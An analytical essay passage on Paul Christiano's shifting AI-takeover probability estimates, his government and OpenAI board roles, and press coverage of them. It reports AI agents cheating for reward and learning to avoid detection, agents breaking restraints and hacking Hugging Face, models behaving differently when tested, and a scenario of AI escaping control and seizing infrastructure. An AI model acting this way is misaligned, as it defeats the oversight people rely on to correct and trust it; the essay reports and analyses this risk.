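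It is reasonable to worry that a leader's beliefs affect which tests get built first, and this is probably what the staff meant by objectivity. AISI was to receive up to $10 million, and NIST was asking Congress for $65 million to carry out important parts of the executive order. With so little money, a head of AI safety who takes the risk of AI takeover seriously might choose tests for dangerous abilities over tests for bias. The same worry applies just as much to someone who is sure that the extreme risks are imaginary, because that person would also choose tests based on a belief nobody can verify.

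Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, defended the appointment. He told VentureBeat that the executive order specifically asked NIST and AISI to work on dangers including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for these tasks. He also rejected the complaint about speed, writing in a social media post that hiring someone quickly should be celebrated because the order's deadlines required it.

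A forum reader questioned how qualified Christiano was on chemical and biological weapons. His background would let him design a test on the subject, but he would need chemists and biologists to say which answers are dangerous.

Kaushik, Christiano's main defender in the VentureBeat report, said he "totally" understood the upset scientists' apprehension. NIST had always done "methodical measurement research that is highly grounded", he said, whereas testing for hypothetical risks from general-purpose models was uncharted territory. If an appointment drove out NIST's best scientists, he hoped Raimondo would weigh what she was losing and reconsider it.

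Kaushik and Bender agreed that the work on extreme risks came from the executive order, but disagreed about whether it was worth doing. That depends on how likely those risks are, which no NIST measurement could settle. The essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that drastic measures meant to stop an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to resemble earlier technologies. This is a strong argument against, for example, banning most AI research because of a speculative estimate. It is a much weaker argument against running tests, which cost little and could show that the fear was exaggerated.

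### Whether he was a "doomer"

The word has no agreed threshold. In 2023 Business Insider used it for Yudkowsky, who thinks AI will almost certainly kill everyone, and described how Christiano disagreed with him. Astral Codex Ten put Christiano's estimate of the risk below the average alignment researcher's. But alignment researchers are an unusually worried group, so a broader comparison is more useful.

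In a 2023 survey, AI researchers estimated how likely AI was to wipe out humanity or permanently disempower it to a comparable degree within a century. The mean answer was 14.4% and the median was 5%. A 50% estimate is ten times that median and looks too pessimistic by comparison.

However, the survey asked a narrower question than the one behind Christiano's 50%. A permanent human dictatorship, for example, would count toward his figure but perhaps not toward the survey's. The closest match is his 22% for AI takeover, or 31% after adding his 9% for mass death without a takeover. The 31% errs on the high side because it includes outcomes in which most people die but humanity does not go extinct. These estimates are four to six times the survey's median and about one and a half to two times its mean.

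Christiano's ten-year estimates also start from the arrival of powerful AI, while the survey's hundred years started in 2023, whether or not such AI ever arrives. A researcher who sees a 20% risk if powerful AI comes, and a 70% chance that it comes within those hundred years, would answer 14% on the survey. This difference could explain part of the remaining gap.

Christiano's 22–31% was close to the average for the more worried half of the researchers, so calling him a doomer on this measure would mean calling many other AI researchers doomers too. The median answer was 5%, so the less worried half averaged between 0 and 5%. For the overall mean to be 14.4%, the other half must have averaged between about 24% and 29%.

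Christiano's lower figure, a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover that kills many or most people, would still have alarmed most readers if reporters had used it to introduce him in 2024. As Axios wrote in September 2026, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand inside an AI lab for enormous uncertainty, but almost nobody would accept that risk from a plane or a drug.

By 2026 some of the press was describing him in nearly opposite terms. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) called him a longstanding believer that AI would take off relatively gradually "and be made safe", to explain why a new and more urgent warning from him was news. That description is also too simple, because he had put the chance of takeover at 22% and his idea of a gradual takeoff was a transition of about a year.

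## 2026: new estimates over one and three years

Christiano stayed at AISI after the dispute over his appointment, including when the Trump administration replaced Biden's and the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In August 2026 he returned to ARC as executive director but kept working for CAISI one day a week. On September 9 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and the board's Safety and Security Committee.

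The OpenAI Foundation gave Christiano's government title as senior technical advisor. It said that in this role he would recuse himself from anything involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations, the work NIST had hired him to do in 2024. He is a non-voting observer on the company's own board. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) wrongly reported that he was joining both boards of directors.

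### The September statement

Christiano published new estimates the same day in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026). He wrote that he now saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", which is close to what he had called AI takeover in 2023. In a footnote, he put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three.

He called these all-things-considered estimates, like those in his 2023 post. He wrote that they expressed his subjective beliefs and were "not a claim to have a model that produces precise or stable estimates".

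The two figures imply that the annual risk rises after the first year. A steady 4% a year would come to about 11.5% over three years (1 − 0.96³). To reach 15%, the risk would have to average nearly 6% a year over the second and third years, assuming no catastrophe has happened before then.

Christiano was concerned partly because AI might soon do AI research without people. OpenAI had predicted that it might be able to do this within 18 months, while Christiano thought it could easily take from several months to several years. After that, better algorithms would produce more and better automated researchers, which would find still better algorithms. If this loop was strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and limited computing power, six months could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He believed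 the result would be superintelligence.

He was also worried about how developers train AI agents. An agent trained to earn high scores may learn to pursue the score itself and cheat when cheating would raise it. Developers can penalize the cheating they catch, but this may only teach the agent not to get caught. As Christiano had argued in August, a powerful enough agent could then escape human control so that it could cheat without being penalized.

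He wrote in September that recent incidents suggested this was more than theoretical. Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026) described several cases of AI agents breaking out of their restraints and entering outside computer systems without OpenAI's researchers knowing.

### The November lectures and interview

Christiano sounded more alarmed two months later, when he gave the Hinton Lectures, a public series that Geoffrey Hinton hosts in Toronto. The lectures took place on the evenings of November 9–11, according to AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*. According to Wells's *Driverless* (2026), he opened by saying there was a high risk of AI takeover within three years. He meant a world in which AI systems are in charge, as humans are today, and in which even the US president could do no more to stop them than one person could to stop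 the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the takeover or shortly afterwards.

Christiano found it hard to say exactly what "high" meant. He said takeover within three years was "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as fast as possible. He hoped the real figure was lower because governments might slow development, but said the risk would still be exceptionally high. He saw meaningful risk in the next six to twelve months, though much of the risk lay later.

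His most quoted remark was that for most people in the room, "the most likely reason they will die is because of an AI accident". An AI accident could be someone's most likely cause of death even at a probability of perhaps 25%, because heart disease, the leading cause of death in the United States, accounts for only about one death in five. If "accident" means a takeover, 25% would be well above the 11% he gave in 2023 for a takeover that kills most people within ten years of powerful AI.

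The next two lectures were about why people might fail to stop a takeover. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reported Christiano's argument that AI systems could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government then tried to shut the systems down, ordinary people might not know whether AI was out of control or the government was abusing its power. Christiano also said that AI systems can recognize when someone is testing them and already adjust their behavior to what they think the evaluator wants. This makes the kind of testing AISI had hired him to do less reliable, because a model that behaves well in a test may behave differently elsewhere.

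The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel then asked Christiano for a probability in *We could be 12 months away from AIs that can overthrow the government*, published on November 16, 2026. Speaking as a private citizen, Christiano said the risk of takeover looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year". He said it would be significantly more than 10% if developers went full speed ahead without precautions that significantly slowed them down. He also gave maybe a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year "on the current development trajectory, if we do not slow".

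It isn't clear how far Christiano's one-year estimate had risen since September. His estimate then was 4%, which in terms of ratios was already "more like" 10% than 1%, since 10% is two and a half times 4% and 4% is four times 1%. Still, he told Patel that a hypothetical risk at some point in the future had become a "pretty severe risk" within 6–12 months, which suggests that his estimate had gone up. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) made his answer sound more exact than it was.

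### What had changed his mind

Constantin reported that Christiano pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. He also cited evidence from METR, which the interview's chapter list summarizes as a doubling of AI progress. In the first Hinton lecture, he discussed how an OpenAI system had hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, earlier in the year. Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, quoted him as saying that the last three to six months had been "extremely alarming" to people following the field closely.

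The mathematics addresses a doubt Christiano had expressed to Patel three years earlier. In *Preventing an AI takeover* (2023), he said there was little proof even in principle that AI systems could do very useful intellectual work, and no trend showing when they might. By November 2026 they had done a great deal of such work.

The hacking incident is a different kind of evidence. It doesn't show that an AI system aims to take power, but Christiano didn't think it had to. He had written in August that nothing conceptually surprising would need to change between a model that hacks Hugging Face for reward and one that tries to take over the US government. The same behavior would only have to appear in smarter models. The argument's main uncertainty is whether it would, because today's systems mostly pursue short-term tasks, and he acknowledged that nobody knew whether more of the current training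 would make models robustly seek reward.

### Why 10% after 22% is not a fall

Christiano's 2026 estimates cover different periods and use different assumptions from his 22% estimate in 2023, so comparing them does not show that he had become more optimistic.

| Date | Probability | Outcome | Period | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 22% | AI takeover | No limit, but almost all within ten years of powerful AI | Realistic efforts to prevent it |
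| April 2023 | 50% | Takeover by AI that humans build | No limit | No policy effort |
| September 2026 | 4% | Irreversible loss of control | One year | Realistic efforts to prevent it |
| September 2026 | 15% | Irreversible loss of control | Three years | Realistic efforts to prevent it |
| November 2026 | About 50% | AI takeover | Three years | Development as fast as possible |
| November 2026 | More like 10% than 1% | AI takeover | One year | Development may slow |
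| November 2026 | About 33% | Superintelligence | One year | Development does not slow |

The 22% estimate covered the whole arrival of powerful AI, whenever that happened. A lower probability over a shorter period can be more worrying. For example, a homeowner should worry more about a 10% chance that the house will burn down this year than a 22% chance that it will ever burn down.

Christiano's estimate of takeover risk without a deadline seems to have changed little since 2023, when it was 22%. In August 2026 he guessed there was a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods would break down before AI became broadly superhuman, and noted that this was similar to his overall probability of takeover. If the total risk is 20–30%, his September estimate of 15% over the next three years means that half to three-quarters of it falls in that period.

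His estimate for the case without restraint also stayed at about 50%, but the November 2026 figure covered only three years. The assumptions aren't identical, since companies could slow down voluntarily without any government policy. In both comparisons, the probability hardly changed but applied to a much nearer period.

### The 2023 timelines

How much closer depends on when he previously expected powerful AI. In the October 2023 interview, Christiano gave a 15% chance by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040 of AI capable of building a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures a star's energy. He took this to mean about a billion times as much energy as all the sunlight that reaches Earth. Building one is a far higher bar than doing human jobs.

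Christiano said the figures were six to nine months old and "pretty made up". During the conversation, he recalculated the 2040 figure from smaller guesses and got about 60%, but he didn't know which answer he would endorse on reflection.

Multiplying his 22% for takeover by his 15% for such AI by 2030 gives a takeover risk of about 3% by 2030. That is probably too low, because AI could take over well before it could build anything on that scale. But even double that figure would be less than half the 15% he gave in September 2026 for the period to September 2029.

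In 2023 Christiano said that a Dyson sphere by 2030 would probably require AI that does human jobs within about three or four years, so he must have given such AI roughly a 15% chance or more by about 2027. In November 2026 he put the chance of superintelligence by November 2027 at one in three. The new figure is higher even though superintelligence is more demanding than AI that does human jobs. However, it assumes that development doesn't slow, whereas in 2023 he wanted to allow for deliberate slowdowns and for people being bad at putting AI to use.

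### Why 10% divided by one third is misleading

The one in three chance of superintelligence within a year, given in November, is conditional on developers not slowing down, while the 10% chance of takeover given that month includes the possibility that they do. Dividing the second figure by the first, which gives 30%, therefore doesn't show how likely superintelligence is to lead to takeover.

Leaving aside takeovers by weaker systems when nobody slows down, the calculation should be:

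P(takeover) = P(slow) × P(takeover if slow) + P(not slow) × P(superintelligence if not slow) × P(takeover if superintelligence and not slow)

If a slowdown is 50% likely and would cut the year's risk to 2%, it contributes one percentage point to the 10%. The remaining nine must come from the half of cases without a slowdown. Only a third of those produce superintelligence, so the risk of takeover once it exists is 0.09 ÷ (0.5 × 1/3), or 54%. If a slowdown is only 20% likely, the same calculation gives 36%. Christiano gave neither the probability of a slowdown nor the risk if one happens, so we can't choose between these figures.

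Dividing the risk at full speed by one third would be better, but he said only that this risk was significantly more than 10%. If he meant 15%, the result would be 45%, and if he meant 20%, it would be 60%. Even these figures could be too low, because superintelligence that arrives in the eleventh month might not take over until the fourteenth. We can conclude only that he probably thought superintelligence built in a hurry was more dangerous than 30% suggests. That would fit Patel's summary of his view, that no current approach has better than even odds of letting people control it.

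Christiano's lower estimates therefore depend on people slowing down, and he doubted they were ready to. He told Patel that if a company delayed a dangerous system, someone might steal it or the methods behind it and carry on. According to Constantin, he said "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems with enough access to take most of their algorithmic work. He wanted both companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they fixed their security, which would take months at least, possibly six to twelve. He admitted that few people shared this view.

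Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thought developers probably would not slow down significantly. If so, the estimate that matters is the one for development at full speed. Two people could therefore agree with all of Christiano's conditional estimates and still disagree about the risk, because they disagree about whether developers will slow down.

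### How the press and critics responded

The word "doomer" appeared in headlines again as soon as Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. Chronicle and the Jordanian site Ammon News ran the same "doomer" headline, and Chronicle credited the story to TechCrunch. In 2024 the label had often come with the 50% figure, but this headline gave no number. Axios called him an "AI safety official" in its headline.

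Reports on the lectures again mixed up periods and outcomes. Wells quoted Christiano's definition of takeover in full, but his subtitle said AI "will probably kill most of us". Christiano had given takeover about even odds only if development went as fast as possible, and said deaths were reasonably likely to follow. Even in that case, the chance of most people dying would be below 50% unless a takeover was certain to kill them.

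In *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved" in One Year*, Wilkins (2026) gave the timeframe for the coin flip as "the next year or so" instead of three years. Wilkins also wrote that AI accidents would become the most likely cause of death "in a matter of months", although Christiano had given no such deadline. The phrase "dead or enslaved" comes from a quotation about a 20% risk within a year. Wilkins attributed the quotation to Christiano, but it may well be another researcher's.

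Wilkins and Dellinger (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Tells Audience an AI Accident Is the Most Likely*, asked why people who believe this keep building AI. Wilkins thought Christiano's seat on the board undermined his position. Christiano had already written that he was joining because OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it rose to the occasion, and that this was not an endorsement of its safety practices. The seat gives him a say in safety oversight, but it also lets OpenAI point to a prominent critic on its board. The objection has no bearing on whether his estimates are right, and it can't be settled until we see whether the committee changes what the company does.

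Olle Häggström was more sympathetic. In *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026), he wrote that the interview gave him further reason to expect transformative changes within months rather than years. As he described Christiano's scenario, a swarm of AI agents takes control of the company that built it, copies itself, seizes internet infrastructure and overthrows the US government. Mowshowitz thought that, apart from the timing, Christiano could have described much the same world in 2016. But the scenario is much faster than the gradual drift that Christiano called his best guess in 2021.

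In December 2026, Wikipedia's table of p(doom) estimates still listed Christiano at 50%, dated May 3, 2023, and citing The Independent's article. A footnote gave a rounded version of the breakdown from his post but mislabeled his 20% estimate for most humans dying as an estimate for human extinction. Replacing the 50% with his latest three-year figure of 15% would have misleadingly suggested that the risk had fallen, because the column had no fixed period or outcome.
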